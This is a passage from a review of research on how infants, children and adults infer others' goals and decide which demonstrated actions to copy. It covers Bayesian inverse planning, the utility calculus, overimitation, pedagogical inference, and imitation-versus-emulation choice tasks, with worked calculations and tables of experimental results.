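In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best version. It failed mainly on a few trials in which the last step fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. So the first experiment alone gives only modest support for the full calculation.

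The third experiment is more convincing and the most relevant to learners whose situation changes. When an alien detoured through the same square from several starting points, people concluded that it wanted to visit that square and expected it to go there from a new starting point too. A larger detour or more examples made them more confident. Bayes' rule produces this pattern because a goal with an extra stop has a lower prior probability, so inferring it requires a path that would be very unlikely otherwise. Repeating the alien's moves from the new starting point would have led somewhere else. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do when the constraints of its environment changed.

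A different version of the theory matched people's judgments best in the third experiment, which is awkward because a theory is hard to refute if researchers can choose its list of goals afterwards. Baker and colleagues answered this well by calculating how well each version explained the aliens' paths, without using anyone's ratings. In each experiment, the version that best explained the paths also best matched people's judgments. A remaining limitation is that the adults knew they were watching intelligent agents and, in the first two experiments, could see all the candidate goals marked with letters.

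### Rewards minus costs

Every goal in the mazes had the same worth, but in everyday life observers also have to work out how much someone wants something. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposed that people do this by assuming that others weigh rewards against costs. The utility of a plan is the reward of its outcome minus the cost of its actions. Observers expect others to pick plans with high utility, with some noise, and to do nothing if every plan's cost exceeds its reward. The theory describes how people think others choose, so it can be useful even if real choices are messier.

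Some choices are therefore more informative than others. Climbing to a high shelf for an orange is good evidence of wanting one, while picking up an orange within reach could reflect a strong wish or a weak one. A refusal is more informative when the orange is within reach, since somebody who won't even stretch out a hand for it can't want it much.

Five-year-olds seem to reason this way. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but chose cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had picked each snack once. In another experiment, two puppets took cookies from a low box rather than crackers from a high one. The children knew that one puppet liked crackers better and the other liked both equally. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, they chose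 the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested 80 infants for the same reasoning in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. In an animation, a character jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a second companion, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It then stood on level ground between the two. If infants had inferred that the character valued the second companion more, they should have looked longer when it approached the first, because this would have surprised them.

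| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time, approaches the less valued companion | Looking time, approaches the more valued companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps to jump | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The character approached each companion equally often, so infants could not have relied on how often it chose each one. Because the obstacle changed, they were also unlikely to be responding only to height, distance or speed. Liu and colleagues concluded that infants have a general notion of effort and use it to infer value.

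Infants may not be able to use this notion for every kind of inference. Liu and Spelke (2016) found that six-month-olds expect agents to minimise the cost of their actions. But Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020), in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What’s Best?*, found no clear sign that ten-month-olds expect an agent to choose the better of two options. After seeing a character repeatedly choose a banana over a strawberry, infants looked longer when it then went for three bananas than when it went for one. If they had expected it to prefer more bananas, they should have looked longer when it went for one. They may have looked longer at the three bananas because these were new to them. Infants also did not reliably expect the character to choose a banana behind a low wall over an identical one behind a high wall. Eye-tracking evidence gives more support to the idea that infants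 compare an agent's options.

### The head touch in numbers

The utility calculus can turn Gergely, Bekkering and Király's explanation of the head touch into a calculation. Suppose that the light is worth 5 to the woman at the lamp, pressing it with a hand costs 1, and pressing it with her head costs 3. If she only wants the light, using her hand has a utility of 4 and using her head has a utility of 2. With a softmax of slope 1 and her hands free, the chance that she uses her head is

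exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(4)) = 7.4 / (7.4 + 54.6) ≈ 0.12

The infant also considers that the head action might matter in itself, perhaps because it is how people work this lamp. Let the prior for this be 0.10, and suppose that someone with this aim always uses her head. After seeing the head touch, the infant's belief that the action matters should be

(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.12) ≈ 0.48

If a blanket occupies the woman's hands, she has to use her head whatever her aim. The action is then equally likely under both aims, so the belief stays at 0.10.

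The infant should choose the action with the higher expected value. Suppose using a hand is worth 4 to the infant and using the head is worth 2, plus another 10 if the head action matters. After the infant sees a woman with free hands use her head, the probability that the head action matters is 0.48, so using the head is worth 2 + 0.48 × 10 = 6.8 and the infant should copy her. If her hands were occupied, the probability is only 0.10, so using the head is worth 2 + 0.10 × 10 = 3 and the infant should emulate her goal by using a hand.

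These numbers are invented. The value of the light doesn't affect the inference, because both kinds of press turn it on, but the slope affects it a lot. With a slope of 0.5 the belief rises only to 0.29, and with a slope of 2 it rises to 0.86. If the woman makes a fresh choice each time, a second head touch raises the belief from 0.48 to 0.89.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cite the original experiment as evidence that infants have an abstract idea of cost. The calculation shows that this explanation is coherent, but not that infants reason this way. The calculation predicts little copying whenever the infant understands that the woman's hands are unavailable, yet infants often copied her once they were familiar with her blanket.

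### When the movement is the goal

The calculation assumed that an observer can take a movement itself as somebody's goal. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, tested whether adults do. Their cartoon character, Tim, jumped, slid left, jumped and slid right. In one version there were balls and boxes, and Tim's movements sorted the balls by colour. In the other, he made the same movements in an empty space.

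All 26 people who saw the balls said that Tim intended to sort them. Of the 102 who saw the empty space, 50 said that Tim intended to make the movements, for example "to jump and roll around". Another 33 imagined an outside goal, such as seeing over something. People who named movement as the goal seem to have believed it rather than lacked a better answer, because 36 of the 43 who named only the movement expected the pattern to continue. Those who imagined an outside goal expected this no more often than chance.

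The movement also had to look deliberate for people to see it as the goal. When a machine pushed a sleeping Tim along the same path, none of 30 people took the movement as Tim's goal, compared with 14 of 30 when Tim moved unaided.

A third experiment addressed the finding by Legare and colleagues that children copy more faithfully when objects end up where they started. One explanation is that people pay attention to a movement when it changes nothing. Schachner and Carey suspected that people do so when the movement is an inefficient way to get something. Tim now held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. None of 30 people took the jumping as the goal. When Tim jumped towards the box and then away again, 10 of 30 did. With further jumps back and forth, between 10 and 13 of 30 did, whether Tim finished at the starting point or nearer the box. These results fit the efficiency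 explanation much better, although at least as many people still suggested a goal beyond the movement itself, such as teasing the box.

Bayes' rule explains why people infer that a movement was itself the goal only as a last resort. Someone might want to make any of countless movements, and the prior probability of movement goals as a group is divided among them. Each one therefore starts out very unlikely, and an ordinary goal is more probable whenever it explains the action well.

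By this reasoning, a prior of 0.10 for the head touch was too high. If that 0.10 were split equally among ten unusual ways of pressing the lamp, the head touch would get 0.01, and seeing a woman with free hands use her head would raise the probability to only about 0.09. Infants would then need several demonstrations, or a reason to expect that the method matters, such as ostensive cues.

Like Keupp and colleagues, Schachner and Carey suggest that some children overimitate because the movement seems to be part of the goal. They cite experiments in which children watched an adult reach for one of her own ears, then grasped the same ear but often used the other arm. When the adult grasped the air beside her ear, children copied the arm movement more often, presumably because reaching for an ear could not explain it. Children showed the same pattern with the toy mouse that hopped either into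 a house or to an empty spot.

The same inference can therefore lead to either emulation or copying. But the evidence that people infer movement goals comes from adults describing cartoons, who weren't asked to copy anything. The experiments with children show copying where the theory predicts it, but they didn't measure what the children thought the goal was. When someone performs a useless step before taking a toy out of a box, Schachner and Carey expect children to infer two goals, making the movement and getting the toy. A child who wrongly thinks the step opens the box would also copy it.

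### When the observer knows of no goal that fits

An observer who sees an action that makes no sense can take the movement itself as the goal. In *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, Uchiyama (2026) proposes another response, called "theory of environment", in which the observer concludes that the world contains something hidden that would make the action worthwhile, and starts exploring. For example, someone who has never heard of a postal service might see a person put an envelope into a metal box in the street and walk away. Inverse planning fails here because it searches only among goals the observer already knows about, and sending a letter is not one of them. The observer can either imitate the action, which Uchiyama describes as turning it into a new goal, or explore to find out what makes it worthwhile.

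In the lamp experiment, an infant using a theory of environment would wonder what else the lamp can do, and might try an elbow or a foot as well as the head. This exploration differs from both emulation and faithful copying, and it could help explain how people discover new techniques, which a learner who only copies would never do. Lyons and colleagues also proposed that children assume a puzzling step does something, but Uchiyama's learner considers many possible mechanisms and has to test them by trying things out.

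The proposal is conceptual, and no experiment has tested it yet. Researchers could test whether people try a wider variety of movements after seeing an unexplained action than after seeing an ordinary one. They would also have to rule out curiosity about a strange object as the cause.

### Copying people who want the same things

A learner can also use an inferred goal to decide whom to copy. If two people at a buffet choose different dishes, it makes sense to copy the one whose tastes resemble yours. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested this with 150 adults in an online game. Players moved around a grid to collect a coloured gem. Each player was given one of two reward functions, which set the value of each colour. They first watched two simulated agents, one of which shared their reward function.

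In the next levels, the players could see which way each agent went but not where the gems were. Sixty-three of the 72 players followed the agent that shared their rewards, in both levels. When the game introduced new gems of unknown value, 50 and then 55 of the 72 still followed that agent. They used the agent's past choices to predict that its next choice would suit them too.

The other 78 players faced a harder problem. They watched two new agents choose among unfamiliar gems, one making the same choices as the agent that shared their rewards. They then chose which of the two to follow. In the first level, 52 of the 78 followed the agent that was probably like them, but in the last level only 41 did, which is no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some players used the last level to find out what the other gem was worth. But only 16 of the 78 mentioned this kind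 of reasoning when they explained their choices, so the evidence that people extend it to strangers is weak.

The first result is stronger, and it shows how people can combine inferring goals with copying actions. The players couldn't plan a route to a gem they couldn't see, but they could infer whose route was worth copying. This strategy depended on the agents being perfect planners with the same abilities as the players. In real life, someone who shares your goal can still be a poor guide, for example if they can swim across a river and you can't.

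### Limits of goal inference

Baker and colleagues point out that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour. A more complicated goal can always fit better, because the observer can add a stop for every bend in the path. The prior limits this, but two careful observers with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same action. More demonstrations help only if the action is more likely under one goal than under another, so watching the woman with the blanket press the lamp a hundred times would leave the belief at 0.10.

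Inferring goals also requires a lot of computation that copying avoids, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every goal under consideration. If the demonstrator may also be mistaken about the situation, the observer needs a plan for every combination of goal and belief, so ten goals and five beliefs require 50 plans. Exact planning under this kind of uncertainty quickly becomes impractical, and Baker and colleagues note that extending their models to handle it would require approximations.

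An observer who reasons perfectly can still infer the wrong goal if they start from wrong assumptions. In the maze experiments, the researchers assumed that the agent knew the whole maze. But if the woman at the lamp uses her head because she wrongly believes the lamp doesn't respond to hands, an observer who doesn't know this will conclude that she cares about using her head. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that we may also think someone unkind for refusing a small favour because we assume it would be as easy for them as it would be for us.

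The observer can also be wrong about how the object works. For example, a child may mistake the child-resistant cap on a jar of raisins for an ordinary one, so that an adult's push on the cap looks like wasted effort. If the child treats the push as noise, it will correctly infer that the adult wanted the raisins, but it will leave out the push and fail to open the jar. If the child instead infers that the adult wanted to push the cap for its own sake, it will copy the push and get the raisins despite being wrong about the goal.

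## Mathematical models of which steps children copy

A child who watches several people open the raisin jar can learn whether the push on the cap matters without understanding how the cap works. If the lid comes off only for people who push, the push is probably necessary. If it comes off whether or not people tap it first, the tapping probably isn't. In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model and tested it on preschoolers. The model takes the demonstrator's goal as known and infers which steps bring it about, whereas inverse planning infers the goal itself.

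### Sequences and their endings

Suppose a demonstrator performs three actions on a toy, A then B then C, and the toy plays music. We can write this as ABC+, where + means the music played. The learner considers the whole sequence, ABC, and its endings, BC and C, as possible causes. If the demonstrator then performs DBC and the music plays again, the learner adds DBC to the possible causes.

A toy may work in more than one way, so each hypothesis is a set of sequences, any of which is enough to start the music. The hypothesis that only ABC works can't explain DBC+, so its probability falls to zero. The hypothesis that BC works explains both demonstrations, and so does the hypothesis that ABC and DBC both work.

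The prior decides between the hypotheses that remain. The chance that a particular sequence is among the causes depends on its number of actions, *n*, and on two parameters, *p* and *b*:

chance of inclusion = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × exp(−b × (n − 2)))

A low *p* means the learner expects few ways of starting the music. A *b* above zero means the learner expects longer sequences to be more likely to start it, perhaps because adults don't usually waste effort on pointless actions. With *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.4, the values that best fitted the children's behaviour, the chance that a sequence starts the music is 0.31 for three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.03 for one. The prior for a hypothesis is the product of these chances for each sequence it includes and one minus the chance for each sequence it leaves out.

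Applying Bayes' rule after ABC+ and DBC+ gives these probabilities:

| What starts the music | Probability | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| ABC and DBC | 0.41 | Picks one of the two at random |
| BC only | 0.22 | BC |
| BC and one of the longer sequences | 0.20 | Picks one of the two at random |
| C only | 0.05 | C |
| Any other combination | 0.12 | Picks one of its sequences at random |

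The learner acts on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. BC therefore has a total probability of 0.34, with 0.22 from the second row, half of the 0.20 from the third and about 0.02 from the last. ABC and DBC have probabilities of 0.28 each, and C has 0.09. BC is the most likely choice, even though the demonstrator never performed it alone and the most likely hypothesis doesn't include it.

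The preference for BC over C comes entirely from the prior. If the learner starts by treating all hypotheses as equally likely, BC and C each get a probability of 0.28. The prior makes no difference if DBC fails to start the music, because ABC is then the only hypothesis left.

### An experimenter who doesn't know how the toy works

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested 81 children, with an average age of four and a half, using a rubbery ball or a stuffed toy. The experimenter said she didn't know how to make the toy play music and suggested trying some things. She then performed five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling, and repeated each one. The children saw one of three patterns. In the "ABC" pattern, the same sequence worked every time. In the "BC" pattern, the first action varied and the music followed whenever the last two were B and C. In the "C" pattern,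 the actions were the same as in the "BC" pattern, but the music always played.

In a second experiment, an experimenter told another 27 children that she knew how the toy worked and would show them, then demonstrated the "BC" pattern.

| Pattern and experimenter | Sequences | Full sequence | BC alone | C alone | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ABC", ignorant | ABC+, DEC, ABC+, EDC, ABC+ | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
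| "BC", ignorant | ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| "C", ignorant | ABC+, ADC+, DBC+, AEC+, EBC+ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| "BC", knowledgeable | ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

With the ignorant experimenter, 20 children copied a full successful sequence and 1 performed BC alone after the "ABC" pattern, compared with 10 and 7 after the "BC" pattern. Those 7 left out the first step because it varied between demonstrations, even though some step had always come before BC when the music played. Confusion probably doesn't explain this, since the "C" pattern was just as complicated and no child responded to it with BC alone.

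This counts against Lyons and colleagues' explanation of overimitation, that children automatically treat every deliberate action as necessary. But the experimenter had told the children that she was guessing, which demonstrators at puzzle boxes don't usually do. When she claimed to know, every child who chose between the full sequence and BC chose the full sequence, as Lyons and colleagues would also predict.

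Buchsbaum and colleagues describe copying the full sequence as a kind of overimitation. This is mild overimitation, because the children could not tell from the musical ball itself that knocking on it was useless. They had only a pattern of successes and failures to go on, and after the "BC" pattern the toy might still have needed some first action.

### What the fits are worth

The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the second. The second figure looks more impressive because Buchsbaum and colleagues kept the same values of *p* and *b* rather than adjusting them to fit the new results.

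However, these correlations rest on very few numbers. The first experiment gives three proportions for each of three patterns, and two free parameters were fitted to them. In the second, the proportions were 100% for the full sequence and 0% for both BC and C, among children who copied one of the three. A model that predicted 80%, 20% and 0% would still have a correlation of 0.97 with these results.

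A high correlation can also hide errors. For the "ABC" pattern, the equations give BC alone a probability of about 0.22, but of the 23 children who copied a full sequence, BC or C, only one copied BC. The equations give C alone a probability of zero because C had already failed twice, yet two children tried it.

The "something else" column is a bigger problem, because it contains 25 of the 81 children in the first experiment and 13 of the 27 in the second. Some were probably exploring, while others had misremembered a sequence. The model can't produce most of these responses, because it includes only the demonstrated sequences and their endings. The correlations therefore describe how the remaining children divided their choices.

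Finally, each child gave only one response, because the toy played as soon as the child performed C, and that ended the test. A 10 to 7 split could therefore come from children who each weigh the two options and choose somewhat at random, as in the model, or equally from ten children who are sure of one answer and seven who are sure of the other.

### Why a teacher's choice is evidence

To explain the effect of the knowledgeable experimenter, Buchsbaum and colleagues added a term for how the demonstrator chooses what to show:

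P(hypothesis | actions, effect) ∝ P(effect | hypothesis, actions) × P(actions | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The middle term is the new one. For someone who tries things at random, it is the same whatever the truth is, so it drops out. A helpful teacher instead favours the actions that will lead the learner to the truth:

P(teacher shows actions | hypothesis) ∝ P(learner believes hypothesis | actions, effect)

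A simplified case shows how this works. A child thinks it equally likely that the toy needs ABC or only BC, and the demonstrator shows only sequences that work. If BC is enough, the teacher can show BC, which would make the child certain, or ABC, which would leave the child at 50%. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these figures shows ABC one time in three. If the toy needs ABC, the teacher has to show ABC. After seeing ABC, the child's belief that all three actions are necessary should therefore be

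(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.33) = 0.75

The belief would stay at 0.50 if someone acting at random had performed the same sequence. It rises to 0.83 if the teacher also takes this inference into account when choosing what to show, because a teacher who knew that the first step was useless would have left it out.

The shift from 10–7 to 14–0 fits this reasoning but has other possible explanations. Children may hear "I'm going to show you how it works" as an instruction to do the same, and "we could try some things" as an invitation to experiment. They could respond to that difference without considering what else the teacher might have shown.

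### What a teacher leaves out

The same theory also predicts, less obviously, that children should learn from what a teacher doesn't show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* with a toy made of coloured pipes. Pulling out a yellow tube made a squeak. The toy also had a pad that played notes, a mirror inside a tube, and a hidden button that switched on a light.

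Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy lights up, and that a teacher would show the light 80% of the time if the toy had one. If the teacher shows only the squeak, the chance of a light falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17. If someone sets off the squeak by accident, the chance stays at 50%, because that person wasn't trying to show everything the toy does.

In the first experiment, 85 preschoolers watched one of four introductions and then played with the toy for as long as they liked. The experimenter taught one group how to make the toy squeak. She gave a second group the same lesson, but then said she had to stop and write something down. A third group saw her discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no squeak.

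| Average per child | Taught | Taught, then interrupted | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time playing | 119 seconds | 180 seconds | 133 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Share of that time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | not measured |
| Different kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The taught children explored least. The most useful comparison is with the children whose lesson was interrupted, because they had received the same ostensive cues and the same promise to show how the toy worked. They apparently thought the teacher might have more to show. The evidence on playing time is weaker, because children who saw the accident didn't play for much longer than those who were taught.

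In a second experiment with 64 children, some overheard the lesson instead of receiving it. Those who overheard the experimenter teach another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 for children she taught directly. Those who overheard her teach their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a lesson for another child suits a child's own knowledge while a lesson for an adult may not. The children might have paid less attention to a lesson for a parent, although they learned to work the squeaker equally well.

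So the inference that makes a teacher's steps worth copying also makes looking for other steps seem pointless. This saves time if the teacher has shown everything, but here the children missed a light, some music and a mirror. The effect is also hard to reconcile with the musical toy results, where 13 of 27 children did something else after the knowledgeable demonstration, compared with 10 of 27 after the ignorant one. Some of those responses were probably mistakes, so they are a poor measure of exploration.

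### Toddlers and capuchins

A later version of the model distinguishes three kinds of demonstrator. The first acts without regard to the result. The second wants the result and picks at random among the sequences that produce it. The third is teaching. In the simplified case above, seeing ABC from the second demonstrator would raise the belief that all three actions are necessary to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the first and 0.75 for the third.

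Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, used this version to study 42 children aged 18 to 30 months. A demonstrator performed two actions, such as spinning a dial and pulling a lever, and a sticker came out. The first action was either on the same box as the second or on a separate box, where it was less likely to matter. The demonstrator read a clipboard throughout, watched the box and ignored the child, or made eye contact and said "Hey, look!"

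The toddlers copied the first action more often when it was on the same box, but the demonstrator's behaviour made no significant difference. Overall, they performed the first action before only 12% of the stickers they obtained. Children aged three to five performed it 67% of the time on the same task, and after a teaching demonstration they copied even the action on the separate box.

This fits poorly with the theory of natural pedagogy, which predicts that toddlers already treat ostensive cues as a sign of teaching. But toddlers may be able to make the inference when they have less to copy. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues, in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration*, found that two-year-olds in the United States explored a toy less after a lesson than after an interrupted lesson, an accident or no demonstration.

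In the model that best fitted the data from Tecwyn and colleagues' toddlers, the learner distinguishes deliberate from aimless actions but doesn't recognise teaching. The version that recognises teaching fitted almost equally well, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the toddlers recognised teaching. The clearest result is the toddlers' prior, which put the probability that a single action is enough at 0.93. This figure may reflect what toddlers believe about causes or how much they can remember.

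Adding a preference for shorter or longer sequences didn't improve the fit for the three- to five-year-olds, although children of about the same age had seemed to favour longer sequences strongly in the 2011 experiments. The tasks differed, but *b* may also have captured assumptions about the demonstrator that the later model represents separately. We should therefore be cautious about treating either parameter as a fixed belief that children apply to every toy.

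In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information when deciding* (2025), Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues compared 39 of these older children with 21 capuchin monkeys. Both species learned from the demonstrations and responded to the plausibility of the first action and to communicative cues. The researchers concluded that only the children may have taken the cues as a sign of teaching. The monkeys could have responded to them because they drew attention to the box. The study covers one monkey species, so it can't show that the inference is unique to people.

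### Learning a recipe

In these models, a learner either keeps a sequence of actions or shortens it. But a learner can also extract a general method from the sequence and apply it to new materials. *Downloading Culture.zip* (Kleiman-Weiner, Sosa and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people often do this, and that it combines the advantages of imitation and emulation. For example, a learner who works out a canoe builder's recipe, "cut down a tree, then hollow it out", can keep that method while adapting the details to a different tree or tool.

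In this account the recipe is a short computer program, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer which program produced what the demonstrator did. Shorter programs have a higher prior probability. The learner also favours programs that could have produced few other results. For example, a program that makes a necklace by picking ten red or blue beads at random can produce 1,024 different necklaces, each with a probability of 1/1,024. A program that alternates the colours can produce only two, each with a probability of 1/2. If the demonstrator's necklace alternates, the second program was 512 times as likely as the first to produce it.

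Watching someone make a necklace provides information that the finished necklace lacks. If a necklace both repeats a pattern and is symmetrical, a repeating program is the likelier explanation when the maker threads it from left to right, and a symmetrical program is likelier when the maker works inwards from both ends. In simulations of ten programs, a learner that saw each bead go on identified the right program from fewer necklaces than one that saw only finished necklaces. Seeing the steps makes the inference more accurate only on average, although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write that it always does. For example, a maker who threads a symmetrical design from left to right out of habit would mislead the observer.

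The researchers then showed adults animations of necklaces being made, with designs that were both repeating and symmetrical. In the first experiment, 145 people rated new necklaces. Those who had seen the maker work from left to right gave relatively higher ratings to repeating designs, while those who had seen the maker work inwards gave relatively higher ratings to symmetrical ones. In the second experiment, 46 people made their own necklaces. Those who had watched the maker work inwards were more likely to make symmetrical necklaces and to work inwards themselves.

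The results support something between pure emulation and pure imitation, because a pure emulator would have ignored the order of the beads and a pure imitator would have had no opinion about new designs. But they don't show that people infer programs, since placing beads in matching pairs may just make symmetry easier to notice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that people overimitate because they are looking for the logic behind an expert's useless steps, and that apes may not look for it.

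### Effort and norms

Buchsbaum and colleagues' model does not account for effort. A learner who is certain that ABC and BC both work chooses each half the time, whereas the utility calculus would favour BC because it takes less effort. Adding a penalty for each action would be easy, but it would make overimitation harder to explain, because children would then need a reason to keep a step they suspect is useless.

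Norms could provide that reason, but the model leaves them out as well. All its hypotheses are about what starts the music, so it can't represent a child who knows that tapping has no effect but taps anyway because that is how people play the game. Buchsbaum and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2011, suggesting that children who see a repeated sequence with no obvious physical result may suspect it has a social purpose.

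In *Children as cultural explorers*, Gelpi and Buchsbaum (2022) argue that the need to learn about unfamiliar causes can't fully explain overimitation. Adults know more than children about how things work, yet in some experiments they overimitate more. Preschoolers also protest when someone omits a step, which suggests that norms matter. Gelpi and Buchsbaum see causal and normative reasons as parts of a continuum, since an action can have both kinds of purpose.

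A model could include norms by adding the hypothesis that a step is part of the activity regardless of what it causes, and by rewarding the learner for performing it. The head-touch calculation did this with an invented bonus of 10. Researchers would need separate evidence of the bonus's size, because otherwise they could choose one to fit any amount of copying.

The effects of experience might provide that evidence. Legare and Nielsen, in *Imitation and Innovation*, propose that children copy a practical skill less exactly and innovate more as they gain experience with it, but continue to copy conventions faithfully.

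The musical toys could also be combined with the puppet tests. After a knowledgeable demonstrator showed the "BC" pattern, a puppet would perform only B and C, and the music would play. A child who had copied the full sequence because it seemed necessary should be surprised and then adopt the shorter one. If a child instead told the puppet that it had done the sequence wrong, the child would be following a rule that isn't in the model.

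## Choice tasks and simulations that pit copying against goal inference

A child gets only a few turns with a musical toy or a puzzle box, so it is hard to tell whether the child copied, inferred a goal or did some of both. Adults can play games with a hundred or more simple choices, which researchers can arrange so that copying the demonstrator and inferring the demonstrator's goal lead to different answers. In these games, copying means picking the same option as the demonstrator. The games involve no new movements, no useless steps and little reason to want to resemble the demonstrator, so researchers can't use them to explain why children overimitate. They are more useful for finding out when each strategy works well and whether people switch between them.

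### Slot machines and a secret colour

In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) scanned the brains of 30 adults, and later another 30, while they played three slot machines. Each machine paid out green, red or blue tokens, and the colours on its front showed how likely each token was. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and the participants didn't know which. On two-thirds of the trials, they watched a video of another player who did know and always chose the best machine on offer. On the rest, they chose for themselves. They could see which token the other player got but not what it was worth, so they couldn't learn just from seeing that player win.

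One machine was out of order on each trial, and it wasn't always the same one. If the other player has mostly chosen the left machine, a copier chooses it too. A learner who infers the goal works out which colour would make those choices sensible, given the machines that were working, and then picks the machine most likely to give that colour. This is a simple form of inverse planning, and it may lead the learner to a machine that the other player had no chance to use.

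Across eight blocks of 30 trials, the researchers varied how often the valuable colour changed and how clear the odds were. The valuable colour changed once in stable blocks and five times in volatile ones. Each machine produced its three colours 75%, 20% and 5% of the time when the odds were clear, and 50%, 30% and 20% of the time when they were less clear. Frequent changes should make copying less reliable, because the other player's choices change more often. Less clear odds should make it harder to work out which machine is best for a given goal.

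Participants' choices depended both on what the other player had recently chosen and on which colour those choices implied was valuable. A mathematical model that shifted between the strategies according to their reliability predicted 77% of choices in the first group and 75% in the second. Copying alone predicted 71% to 72%, and goal inference alone predicted 68%. Charpentier and colleagues also checked which single strategy better explained the choices in each kind of block, and got the same pattern in both groups:

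| | Clear odds | Blurred odds |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable colour changed once | Goal inference | Copying |
| Valuable colour changed five times | Goal inference | No difference |

The shift was modest, smaller than the differences between individuals. In the first group, the estimated weight on goal inference was 0.60 in volatile blocks with clear odds and 0.47 in stable blocks with blurred odds. In the second group, the estimates were 0.55 and 0.43.

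The evidence that people mix the strategies is stronger than the evidence that they change the mix. The estimated weights come from a model that assumes people shift toward whichever strategy is more reliable, and none of the nine models the researchers had planned to compare used a fixed mixture. The table doesn't depend on that assumption, but goal inference makes more confident predictions when the odds are clear, which could improve its fit even for someone who never changes strategy. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, a later study by Charpentier and Wu, examined a related choice between learning from one's own experience and learning by watching. It found that some people used a fixed mixture and others relied on a single strategy.

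### Brain signals and a simpler kind of copying

In both groups, activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and the left temporoparietal junction rose and fell with the reliability of goal inference. The temporoparietal junction is often active when people think about what others want or believe. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and several other areas increased when the other player's choice should have changed a participant's mind about which colour was valuable.

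The results for copying were less consistent. In the first group, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex tracked how reliable copying was. The researchers preregistered this effect as a prediction for the second group, but the second group did not show it. They had assumed that copiers keep a running tally of the other player's choices. They then tried a simpler version, in which people repeat whichever available option the other player chose most recently. With this "one-step" copying, the model predicted 76% to 77% of choices in both groups with fewer adjustable parameters. It also matched a signal that appeared in both groups when the other player switched to a different machine, in a brain area involved in preparing movements.

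One-step copying is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing both sets of data, so the second group is no longer an independent test of it. Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, add that small brain-scanning studies often miss real effects, so the failed replication is weak evidence that the original signal was spurious. They also question whether models built for such an artificial game will apply to other kinds of learning from observation.

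If the simpler account is right, people mainly infer the goal when they can and copy the last choice they saw when they can't. An economics experiment fits this account. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of eight to guess whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Everyone saw all the balls the group had drawn. People who could also see the others' guesses were right more often, although those guesses added no information to the draws. They relied on the guesses mostly when the draws were nearly even. They were inferring the contents of an urn rather than anyone's goal, but they too seem to have copied when the evidence was hard to interpret.

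### The missing boat

Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, adapted the slot-machine task into a fishing game. Each day, two of three boats were available and only one of three kinds of fish was valuable. Participants knew what each boat tended to catch but not which fish was valuable. On about 65% of days they watched a mentor who always knew this, and on the other days they chose a boat themselves.

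Each block began with three days of watching and a choice that distinguished between the strategies. Suppose trout are valuable, and boat A catches trout 80% of the time and perch 20%, boat B perch 80% and carp 20%, and boat C carp 80% and trout 20%.

| Day | Boats available | Mentor's choice | Goal inferrer's belief that trout are valuable | Copier's values for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | C | 50% | 0 and 0.30 |
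| 2 | A and B | A | 100% | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| 3 | B and C | C | 89% | 0.30 and 0.51 |

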